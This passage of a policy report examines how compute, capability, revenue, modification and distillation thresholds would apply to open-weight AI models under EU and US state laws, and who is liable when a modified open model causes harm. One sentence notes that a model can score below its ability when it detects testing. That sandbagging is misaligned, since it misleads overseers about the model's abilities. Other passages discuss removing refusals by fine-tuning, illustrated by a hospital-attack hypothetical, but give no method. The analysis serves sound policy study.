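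Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, based on a pattern in the data. Each tenfold increase in model size had received about ten times as much total compute, so roughly 90% of a year's training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. They also assumed that the largest model would take between 5% and 50% of the total. A smaller share leaves more compute for other models of similar size. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

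The forecast for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶, with a median of 81. These are 90% intervals, so 5% of the runs gave a lower number and 5% a higher one. The count is cumulative, so it includes models that their developers have since replaced.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside the predicted interval. Data from those same years had shaped the method's assumptions, so later counts are a better check. The method gave 23 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024, and Epoch had found 24. For the end of 2025 it predicted 32 to 64, and Epoch's list had already reached 33 by the middle of that year.

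The forecast for the end of 2026 is 51 to 119 models above 10²⁵ and 12 to 38 above 10²⁶. Epoch AI separately projects around 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, which is within that range. Estimates for individual models confirm far fewer. Epoch has published figures above 10²⁶ for Grok 3, Grok 4 and, as a speculative estimate, Claude Opus 4. It lists the compute of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as unknown because their developers have released too little information. The true number could match the forecast, but public data can't confirm it.

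The hardware assumption behind the 3.4-fold growth rate has held up reasonably well. It was that suitable computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, with a larger share going to AI each year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Epoch's database covers only notable models (widely used, highly cited, expensive or otherwise prominent), so it can miss lesser-known open ones. Kumar and Manning also note that regulation could make companies less willing to release models above a threshold, which their forecast does not account for. If the 2028 count is lower than they predicted, possible reasons include this deterrent effect and slower growth in computing power. The forecast has no separate figure for open models. If they kept their one-in-eight share, the median for 2028 would include about 20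 open models above 10²⁵, but that share is based on only four open models, which are weak evidence of a trend.

### Fixed thresholds and thresholds that move with the frontier

All the thresholds in these laws are fixed numbers, although regulators can change some of them. As chips improve and companies buy more of them, a fixed threshold covers more models, including those from less wealthy developers. Epoch AI found that only two models released in 2020 exceeded the EU's lowest threshold, 10²³ FLOP, compared with more than 40 released in 2023. Today, the models below that threshold are nearly all small ones, such as K2-Horizon 0.9B.

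The state laws' threshold could follow the same course for open models, but the timing depends on how fast open-model developers scale up. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, an open developer now at 10²⁵ FLOP would reach 10²⁶ in about 17 months. DeepSeek has scaled more slowly. Pre-training V4-Pro took three times the compute of DeepSeek-V3, which came out about 18 months earlier. At DeepSeek's pace, the same tenfold increase would take a little over three years.

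A rule could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning examine one version that would cover every new model within a factor of ten of the largest. Their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals between 6 and 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, whereas the number of models above a fixed threshold rises faster each year.

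This kind of threshold would be much less restrictive for open-weight developers. The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would be a tenth of that, or 5 × 10²⁵. No model in the table reaches it. Llama 3.1 405B would have been covered on its release in 2024, when the largest known run was about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the threshold would have been 5 × 10²⁴. Since then, closed developers have increased their training compute faster than open ones, so the threshold would have risen above the open models' compute.

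Whether that is a defect depends on which risk the rule is meant to reduce. If regulators care about what a model can do in absolute terms, the threshold should stay where it is, or fall as training becomes more efficient. A model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become less able to do so when xAI trains a larger one, and its weights remain available permanently. But if regulators care about marginal risk, as NTIA recommended, an open model well behind the frontier may add little. Defences may also have improved in the meantime. Kumar and Manning leave open whether absolute or relative compute is the better guide to risk.

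A relative threshold is also hard to apply because it depends on the size of the largest run, and Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is speculative. With an error of up to a factor of 30 in either direction, the threshold could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cover nearly every model in the table, to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would cover none. A law could solve this by requiring developers to report their compute confidentially to the regulator.

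### Is compute a good first filter?

Heim and Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in 2024, when the EU's had just become law and an American executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. They accepted that compute was a crude measure of risk but argued that it was the best available way to decide which models deserved a closer look. A developer can calculate it easily and estimate it before training starts, which is impossible with test results. The company that supplies the computing power can check the figure. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small developers, and a developer who uses less compute to stay below it should normally end up with a less capable model. Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold to trigger notification and testing, and the test results, rather than compute, to determine which precautions the developer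 had to take.

Heim and Koessler were answering critics such as Sara Hooker, who had argued that compute was a poor guide to risk and that thresholds would soon be out of date. They expected efficiency gains to weaken the link between compute and capability gradually, but for open-weight models it has weakened quickly. V4.1-Flash matched V4-Pro within the same year with at most a third of the active parameters, so training it on the same amount of data would have taken at most a third of the compute. A developer can therefore release a highly capable model that falls below a threshold without trying to evade the law.

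Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes, has weakened another part of Heim and Koessler's argument. They recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because later training usually took about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the largest comparable case they knew of. It is no longer safe to assume that later training is so small. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, and Epoch AI's estimates of 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 imply that this added about 18%. For Kimi K3, Moonshot trained nine separate teacher models and combined their skills in the final model, according to genaiassembling. Training and evaluation together used 51.2 million sandboxes, which are isolated environments where a model can practise tasks.

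The laws count later training. The AI Act's preamble includes "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning", and California's SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. It is less clear how much of the compute used for nine teacher models counts toward the one model Moonshot published. For a model as close to the threshold as V4-Pro, the answer to such a question could determine whether the EU's systemic-risk duties apply.

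The thresholds don't count compute used after training, though a reasoning model can often do better if it works longer on each answer. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train, a quarter of V4-Pro's total. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash performs comparably to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget, though it still trails on factual knowledge and the hardest multi-step tasks. A company can limit that budget for a closed model, but anyone who downloads an open model can set it as high as their hardware allows.

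Missing disclosure mainly affects the public. Developers must notify the EU when a model meets its compute threshold, so officials may know whether V4-Pro and Kimi K3 do, even though outsiders don't. But officials depend on the developer to count compute honestly, and nobody else can check the figure without a token count or hardware records.

If the EU lowered its systemic-risk threshold from 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold would cover more of the efficient models, including all five in the table from DeepSeek-V3 to Kimi K2 Thinking. It would also cover older and weaker models such as Qwen-2.5 72B. It might still miss V4.1-Flash, which would have taken between 1.5 and 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train if it had used the same 32 trillion tokens as V4-Flash.

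## What changes when the line is drawn by capability, revenue or modification

A rule based on capability would probably cover DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is far below the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, and exclude Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above that threshold but more than two years old. Under a revenue threshold, developers of equally capable models can have different duties because they earn different amounts. Rules on modification determine when a company that changes someone else's model takes on duties of its own.

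### The EU's capability test

EU law uses compute as a stand-in for capability. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which benchmarks and other technical tools can establish. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks.

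The Act defines these capabilities as ones that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission (2025) confirmed in its guidelines for general-purpose models that this level rises as the most advanced models improve. Taken literally, the definition excludes every open model, because even the best of them trail the leading closed ones. But the guidelines also use looser wording, "amongst the most advanced models", which could include models a few months behind. On that reading, Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash would probably qualify. Llama 3.1 405B and the smaller models of 2024 and 2025 would not, though some might have when they were new.

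A line fixed at a capability level, such as Grok 3's score on Epoch AI's index, would give a different result. Kimi K2 Thinking scores slightly higher, so it would stay above the line permanently, as would most leading open models released since. Llama 3.1 405B would probably fall below it, because it already trailed the best closed models seven months before Grok 3 was released.

The capability test can also exempt a model from the rules. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can try to show with benchmark results that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the guidelines treat them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. This exemption could be useful to open-weight developers, whose models may be large but less capable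 than the most advanced ones.

Unless the Commission adds benchmarks, a provider has to notify it only if a model was trained with high compute or is a large modification of a systemic-risk model. DeepSeek therefore has no duty to report V4.1-Flash, however well it performs, and the Commission has to find such small models itself before it can designate them. The additional duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. The provider of a closed model could then test it and restrict access, but if the weights are already public, people will have copied them before the provider has to assess the risk.

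The European Commission's preliminary guidance on AI agents notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can decide whether it is designated. The Commission has been slow to develop the criteria further. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, describes an internal document from February that lowered their priority for the year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI Act*, reported that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ FLOP and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A team that size would struggle to test every promising small model as well as the large ones.

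### Testing a model to find out whether it must be tested

A capability threshold is circular, because a developer has to test the model to learn whether the law requires testing. Heim and Koessler avoided the problem by using compute to decide which models to test. The EU partly addresses it by letting providers who contest the presumption submit benchmark forecasts before they finish training, based for example on how performance grows with scale. A legislature could instead require a short screening test for every model, but that would impose testing on the small developers that thresholds are meant to spare.

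Chance also matters when a test allows only a few attempts. Suppose a law covered any model that succeeded in at least three of ten attempts, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did on one of AISI's simulated attacks. A model with a true success rate of 20% would cross the line by luck in about one test out of three, and one with a true rate of 40% would stay below it in about one out of six. With 100 attempts and a line at 30, both error rates fall to between 1% and 2%, but the testing costs ten times as much.

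Scores also depend on the effort put into testing, so the same weights could fall on either side of a threshold with different thinking budgets. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold can test with less time and fewer tools. A model can also score below its ability if it detects that it is being tested. Results at the developer's default settings are a poor guide to what an open-weight model can do, because users can choose their own settings and keep improving the model after release.

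Providers partly decide for themselves what "frontier" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, as Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. This would help the Commission compare two providers' results, but the Commission would still have to decide which result to use as a threshold.

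Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once most new models score near the maximum, a test no longer distinguishes between them, and if its questions leak into training data, scores rise without any gain in ability. A regulator therefore has to keep replacing the tests, which makes it harder for developers to predict whether a planned model will fall under the rule.

The American state laws leave companies to set capability thresholds in their own frameworks. These thresholds determine how a company treats a model the law already covers, but they can't extend the law to a model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

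### The case for a revenue threshold

The $500 million revenue test in California and New York matters only for developers that have also trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. No model in the compute table used that much, so the test makes no difference to any of them today. It would matter if legislators lowered the compute threshold or open developers trained models above it.

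Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI earn far more than $500 million, so a rule based on revenue alone would cover Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot and Z.AI are much younger, and either might earn less than that in a given year. DeepSeek is harder to classify because it grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and both state laws add the revenue of any company under common control. Non-profits such as the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the Olmo models, would almost certainly not be covered. A revenue rule could therefore cover gpt-oss-120b but not Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is newer and much more capable.

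Legislators introduced the revenue line to protect small companies. In its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The final law raised it to $500 million. A developer just above the line can afford lawyers, evaluators and compliance staff that a company of twenty people can't.

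Revenue is also easy to apply. According to the text on AGORA, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Revenue does well on all three criteria, at least for companies that publish accounts. Compute is also predictable, but outsiders often can't check it. Capability is the least predictable and least simple test, although outsiders can test an open model once its weights are public.

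The objection to a revenue threshold is that revenue measures a developer's ability to pay for precautions, not the danger of its model. Revenue is an especially poor guide to danger for open-weight models, because a developer that gives a model away may never cross the line, while one that sells access to the same model may cross it with fewer users. The California legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53. It found that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need further legislation. An earlier version of the bill would have required the attorney general to propose a remedy to the legislature if such developers became dangerous, but would not have let the attorney general add them to the regulated group directly.

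Revenue also lags behind a company's resources. Because the state laws look at the previous calendar year, a start-up whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2027 to $2 billion in 2028 would not become a large developer until 2029. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two acts, says New York's original test was based on spending instead. It covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, which would have included a well-funded laboratory with no sales. New York replaced it with California's revenue test in March 2026. Unlike California's law, the amended act also exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research, and a public-private research consortium called Empire AI.

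The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 federal discussion draft, would set two revenue tiers, again only for developers that exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists a public safety framework and outside audits among the duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Developers with between $50 million and $500 million would have to publish a report with each release and report serious incidents. Those below $50 million would have none of these duties. Safe Superintelligence, which has raised more than $3 billion but had no revenue when the draft came out, could therefore train and publish a very large model without meeting any of these requirements. California would still require a short transparency report from it, but the draft would suspend for three years state laws aimed at model development, which could remove that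 requirement too.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a regulated developer

Open weights make it easy for another company to change a model, and rule-makers have to decide how large a change makes that company responsible for the result. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

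Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the one-third threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. To pass it, a company retraining all the model's parameters would have to use more than 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of Meta's 15.6 trillion. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so its threshold is 1.1 × 10²⁴. The later training that produced R1 took only about 18% of V3's compute, yet it made the model much better at reasoning. DeepSeek did that training itself, and the guidelines treat a provider's later training as part of the same model. An unrelated company that did the same training would have stayed well below the threshold.

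The Commission chose a proportion because the same fine-tuning job takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would have penalised companies that work with large models. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach one third today and describes the rule as forward-looking, and its *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional. The test in the guidelines is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and one third is only an indication of that. The Commission could therefore try to apply the rule to someone who uses little compute to remove the safeguards from a dangerous model, but such a person has little reason to expect it.

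A company that passes the threshold need only document its modification, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the data it used. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one is also classed as a systemic-risk model, and the company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold. The limit is then 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. If Kimi K3 poses systemic risk, a fine-tuner who can't estimate its compute could train its 104 billion active parameters on about 5.3 trillion tokens before becoming a provider. If it doesn't, the limit is about 53 billion tokens, a hundredth as many, even though the model is less regulated.

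Another gap is that a model just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold could be modified to exceed it without anyone having a systemic-risk provider's duties for the modified model. If an outside company added 5 × 10²³ FLOP to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 9.7 × 10²⁴, the total would be 1.02 × 10²⁵, since the guidelines count the compute used to train an earlier model whose weights a developer reuses. But the company would not become a provider, because its addition is only about 5% of the original compute.

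A provider can also shift its duties by clearly forbidding distribution and use of its model in the EU. If another company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company counts as the model's provider. A small European firm could then become responsible for documenting a model it had no part in training.

California and New York have no proportional rule. Both count later training toward the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, and Cooley warns that it could push a model past that line. It is unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the original training. The definition of a frontier model includes the original run, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used". Under the second wording, a company that adds a little training to another firm's model would stay outside the law. The question matters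 little in practice until an open model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Three ways to deal with downstream developers

A threshold set at a fixed share of compute catches changes that use a lot of compute, but it can miss the removal of safeguards, which takes little. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers what else regulators could do. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another developer's model through fine-tuning, scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in stages) or other techniques. Such changes can increase risk by adding capabilities or weakening safeguards, even if the person making them means no harm.

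Regulators could require downstream developers who modify a model to test it for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents, among other duties. But these developers range from individuals to large corporations across the world, and many know too little about the original model to test their version well. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit such duties to developers likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

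A regulator could instead make the upstream developer guard against later changes, through stronger safeguards or limits on what others may modify. Upstream developers are far fewer than the people who modify their models, and they usually have more money and expertise. But they can't foresee every modification, and they might protect themselves by becoming too restrictive. If their safeguards fail, the regulator may have no direct power over the person who defeated them.

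The remaining option, and the lightest, is to add no new regulation, issue voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies. Williams and colleagues think this may not be enough. They recommend voluntary guidance for upstream and downstream developers, some duties for upstream developers, and targeted regulation of downstream developers if needed.

The preference for upstream duties strongly affects open-weight releases. A company that offers fine-tuning through its API can inspect the training data and refuse a request. An open-weight developer has to build in safeguards that survive fine-tuning, remove hazardous knowledge before release or withhold the weights. If it can't make the safeguards strong enough, an upstream duty gives it a reason not to release the model. Duties placed directly on downstream developers give it less reason to hold back, but they are hard to enforce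 against anonymous users spread across many countries.

### Distillation

A developer can also pass on a model's abilities without sharing its weights. In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces outputs, and a developer trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce them. The student can acquire much of the teacher's ability with far less compute than it took to train the teacher.

Under the EU's guidelines, a student model's compute total includes the compute used to generate private training data, even data the developer discarded. It doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher model or to generate publicly accessible data.

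Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate a trillion tokens and trains a student with 20 billion parameters on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what training on it takes:

generation: 2 × (405 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP

training: 6 × (20 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The total is 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a fortieth of the compute used to train Llama. If the developer generated ten tokens for every one it kept, the total would rise to 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the systemic-risk threshold. If the developer published all the generated data, only the 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP used to train the student model would count.

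The same rule affects whether V4-Pro and Kimi K3 exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, since DeepSeek and Moonshot trained several specialist or teacher models before each final one. The training of those earlier models counts if the developers merged the models' weights, but not if they transferred the skills by distillation.

According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law on Heels of White House Executive Order* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a model above 10²⁶ FLOP if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The March 2026 amendment removed this clause, and California's law never had one. A company that hasn't trained a frontier model itself can now distil one into a small model and publish the weights without taking on the duties for frontier models. If it has trained one, it is still a frontier developer, but the small model needs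 no transparency report.

### What developers do near the line

Thresholds give developers a reason to stay on the unregulated side, but there is little direct evidence that any developer has changed a release to do so. V4-Pro falls just below the EU threshold, but this is weak evidence because a chip shortage explains it equally well. The guidelines accept estimates within 30% of the true figure, so a developer near the threshold could honestly report a number on either side of it.

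Companies already distil large models and publish the smaller versions. DeepSeek released several small models distilled from R1 in January 2025, before the EU's duties applied. Such releases, like the smaller open models from OpenAI and Google, have ordinary business reasons, so they are little evidence that developers are avoiding regulation. They do show that developers could use distillation to stay below a compute threshold if the duties above it became expensive enough.

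Splitting a company in two is so far only a predicted response. The state laws' rule on affiliates blocks the simplest version, in which an owner puts the model in a subsidiary with no revenue, but it would not stop an independent partner from publishing the model. The EU counts later training done on the provider's behalf, but an independent company can continue the training and stay below the one-third threshold, and several companies could do this in turn.

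Another prediction is that developers will deliberately run weak tests, which would be hard to detect because they choose the test conditions. Open weights offer some protection, since anyone can repeat the test after release. Repeating it may expose a misleading score, but too late for a rule meant to inform the decision to publish.

The table shows how each criterion would affect the ten models in the compute table, or versions that other companies make from them.

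| Criterion | Models covered | Models missed | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Llama 3.1 405B; probably Kimi K3; V4-Pro too close to call | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and other efficient models | Train just below the line; distil a larger model |
| Capability near the current frontier | Probably Kimi K3, V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash | Llama 3.1 405B and other older models | Test weakly; publish before designation |
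| Capability fixed at Grok 3's score | Kimi K2 Thinking; almost certainly V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and V4.1-Flash | Probably Llama 3.1 405B; K2-Horizon 0.9B | Test weakly; leave improvements to users |
| Revenue above $500 million, without a compute test | Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b | Possibly the Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek models | Publish through an independent company |
| Revenue above $500 million and compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | None | Almost certainly all ten | None needed at present |
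| Modification above one third of the original compute | Versions that an outside company retrains on a very large scale | Versions with R1-scale improvements or without safeguards | Divide the training among independent companies |
| Distillation from a model above 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost above $5 million (New York's repealed clause) | Expensive students of the largest models | Cheap students; students of smaller teachers | Use a smaller teacher; spend less than $5 million |

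## Who is liable when a modified open model does harm

Someone harmed by a modified copy of an open-weight model can sue the company that published the original, and in the United States negligence is the most promising claim. No court is known to have decided such a case. Strict liability, which makes a defendant pay even if it was careful, is harder to apply to published weights, partly because American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive says that it is. The directive covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

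Suppose a company publishes a model that is very good at finding software flaws but is trained to refuse to attack real systems. A hobbyist removes the refusals by fine-tuning and posts the altered copy online. A criminal uses that copy to shut down a hospital group's network for two weeks. Delayed treatment injures patients, whose losses come to $40 million, and the hospital group loses another $260 million, mostly in revenue. The police never find the criminal and the hobbyist has no money, so the patients and the hospital group sue the developer.

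### Negligence

Plaintiffs must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their losses.

Courts generally hold people responsible for risks that their own conduct creates, but not for failing to control strangers. The developer will argue that it merely failed to control two strangers, and the patients will reply that publishing the weights was itself the risky conduct. The reasoning in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot, partly supports the patients. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed, reasoning that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. An open-weight developer can control the risk only until it publishes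 the weights, so the same reasoning supports a duty to take care over testing and release, but hardly a duty to monitor downloaded copies.

The patients also never used the model. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), an analysis of liability for crimes involving AI agents, suggests that developers may owe a duty to third parties who use or interact with their products, but that group does not obviously include the patients. The hospital group has a different problem, because many states don't let strangers recover purely financial losses through a negligence claim, and most of its $260 million is lost revenue.

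If there is a duty, the next issue is whether the developer took reasonable care. A well-known but disputed test compares the cost of a precaution (B) with the reduction in the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Suppose stronger safeguards would have cost the developer $2 million and cut the chance of this $300 million attack from 3% to 2%. The expected saving is 0.01 × $300 million, or $3 million, so leaving them out was negligent. It would not have been negligent if they had cost $4 million. The same test applies to keeping the weights private, which would have removed the whole 3% risk and saved an expected $9 million. But other people would then have lost the use of the model, so publishing was reasonable if they gained more than $9 million from it.

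Under negligence, courts can weigh those benefits even when the developer earns nothing from them. This is one reason the legal scholar Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis for governing these models through tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Most scholarship on AI liability has been hostile to negligence. But according to the abstract in The ALI Adviser, Ramakrishnan considers it the only tort broad and flexible enough to cover all the important routes to harm, including open-source release, poorly secured weights, and models that a company uses only internally.

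Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, rejects any special exemption for openness. He compares such an exemption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits, and argues that giving a model away may be generous and useful but doesn't remove the usual reasons for requiring care. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems to encourage their growth, even though openness may increase misuse. The developer in the example would not qualify if it sells access to the same model or, like most developers, keeps its training data private. Choi's position is compatible with Ramakrishnan's, since a model's public benefits can justify some risk without excusing a developer that skipped a cheap precaution.

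The developer can't defend itself simply by showing that its competitors were equally careless. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver, although few tugboats had one. They argue that voluntary standards, such as the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already have legal weight because courts can use them to decide what is reasonable. A plaintiff could use the EU's Code of Practice in the same way, since it calls for safeguards that withstand hostile fine-tuning.

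Safety testing can produce evidence for both sides of a lawsuit. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts admit a company's safety reports as proof of what it knew or could foresee, and that brittle safeguards can be evidence of a lack of care. If the developer's own report says that an afternoon of fine-tuning removes the refusals, the plaintiffs will show it to the jury. This could tempt a company not to test, especially for dangers that nobody has documented yet. The temptation is weaker for fine-tuning, because it is such a well-known way to remove safeguards that the developer could hardly call the danger unforeseeable, and failing to test for it would look careless.

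### The hobbyist and the criminal

The developer's best argument is that two other people made independent choices between its release and the hospitals' losses. A third party's deliberate crime often relieves the earlier party of liability, but usually not when the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct negligent. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's keys on the pavement can still be liable if a burglar uses them. Likewise, if publishing a capable hacking model with weak safeguards was negligent because criminals might use it, a criminal's use of it usually doesn't relieve the developer of liability.

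*The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers a similar defence for developers when a user jailbreaks a model, or gets around its safeguards. The developer would have to prove who the user was, that the user jailbroke the model, and possibly that its own safeguards were sufficient. An open-weight developer has no logs to identify the user, but it may find the modification easier to prove because the altered file is online and anyone can compare it with the original.

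OpenAI is making similar arguments for a closed model. In suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, it has told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. An open-weight developer would have a stronger claim of ignorance because it never sees users' conversations.

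Kierans and colleagues think developers should remain responsible for misuse by others. They compare this to nuclear power, where an operator is liable for harm that third parties cause if its security was inadequate. The analogy fits stolen weights better than published ones, because a nuclear operator does not deliberately give away its fuel. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would instead protect participating developers from tort claims over user misuse.

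The plaintiffs must also show that the attack would not have happened without the developer's negligence. If the criminal could have downloaded an equally capable model from another company, better safeguards on this one might have changed nothing. A developer that was first to publish a new capability would have a much weaker defence on this point than one that published something already widely available. In effect, the court would be assessing what NTIA calls marginal risk, but the plaintiffs would have to prove what the criminal would have done when nobody can question him.

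The hobbyist is easier to blame because they removed the safeguards on purpose and shared the result with strangers. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, lists split liability as one of four typical risks of fine-tuning and wants the rules to distinguish between developer, fine-tuner and deployer. That would put much of the responsibility on the hobbyist in this case, but the patients would still have no one who could compensate them.

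### Is a model a product?

Under strict product liability, the patients would have to prove that the model was a product, that it was defective, and that the defect injured them, but they would not have to prove carelessness. In American law, these rules developed for physical goods such as cars and water heaters, and courts have generally refused to apply them to ideas and information.

The Florida judge ruled that the app was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its answers. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the company had sought dismissal by arguing that software is not a tangible good. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The judge made these preliminary rulings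 on the assumption that the mother's allegations were true, and Character.AI has since settled, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026).

The law professor Eric Goldman considers the division unworkable. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it says and does, and that intangible things should never count as products. The division is even harder to apply to published weights, because a file of weights has no age checks, reporting button or other app features, and almost everything it does is produce output. The patients would have to argue that the ease of removing the refusals is a design choice separate from anything the model writes.

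Other courts have not settled the matter. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, but the court would not extend product liability to those features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues that California should extend it. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California Superior Court judge coordinated the suits against OpenAI without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI denies ChatGPT is a product in the Florida State University suits.

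The Florida ruling also allowed the mother's claim that Google was liable as a component maker. She alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and provided cloud services tailored to Character.AI's needs. The judge added that building on similar technology Google had made public would not be enough. An open-weight developer could cite that remark, though it concerned similar technology rather than a download of the model that caused the harm. Goldman fears that such liability could reach any company that lets others build on its model, which would push developers to offer only their own closed services.

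Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. A company that deploys and substantially modifies a system could be liable as if it were the developer. The hobbyist might share liability, but the bill would not automatically excuse the original developer. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a later bipartisan push to make both users and makers of AI civilly and criminally liable.

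### Is removable protection a defect?

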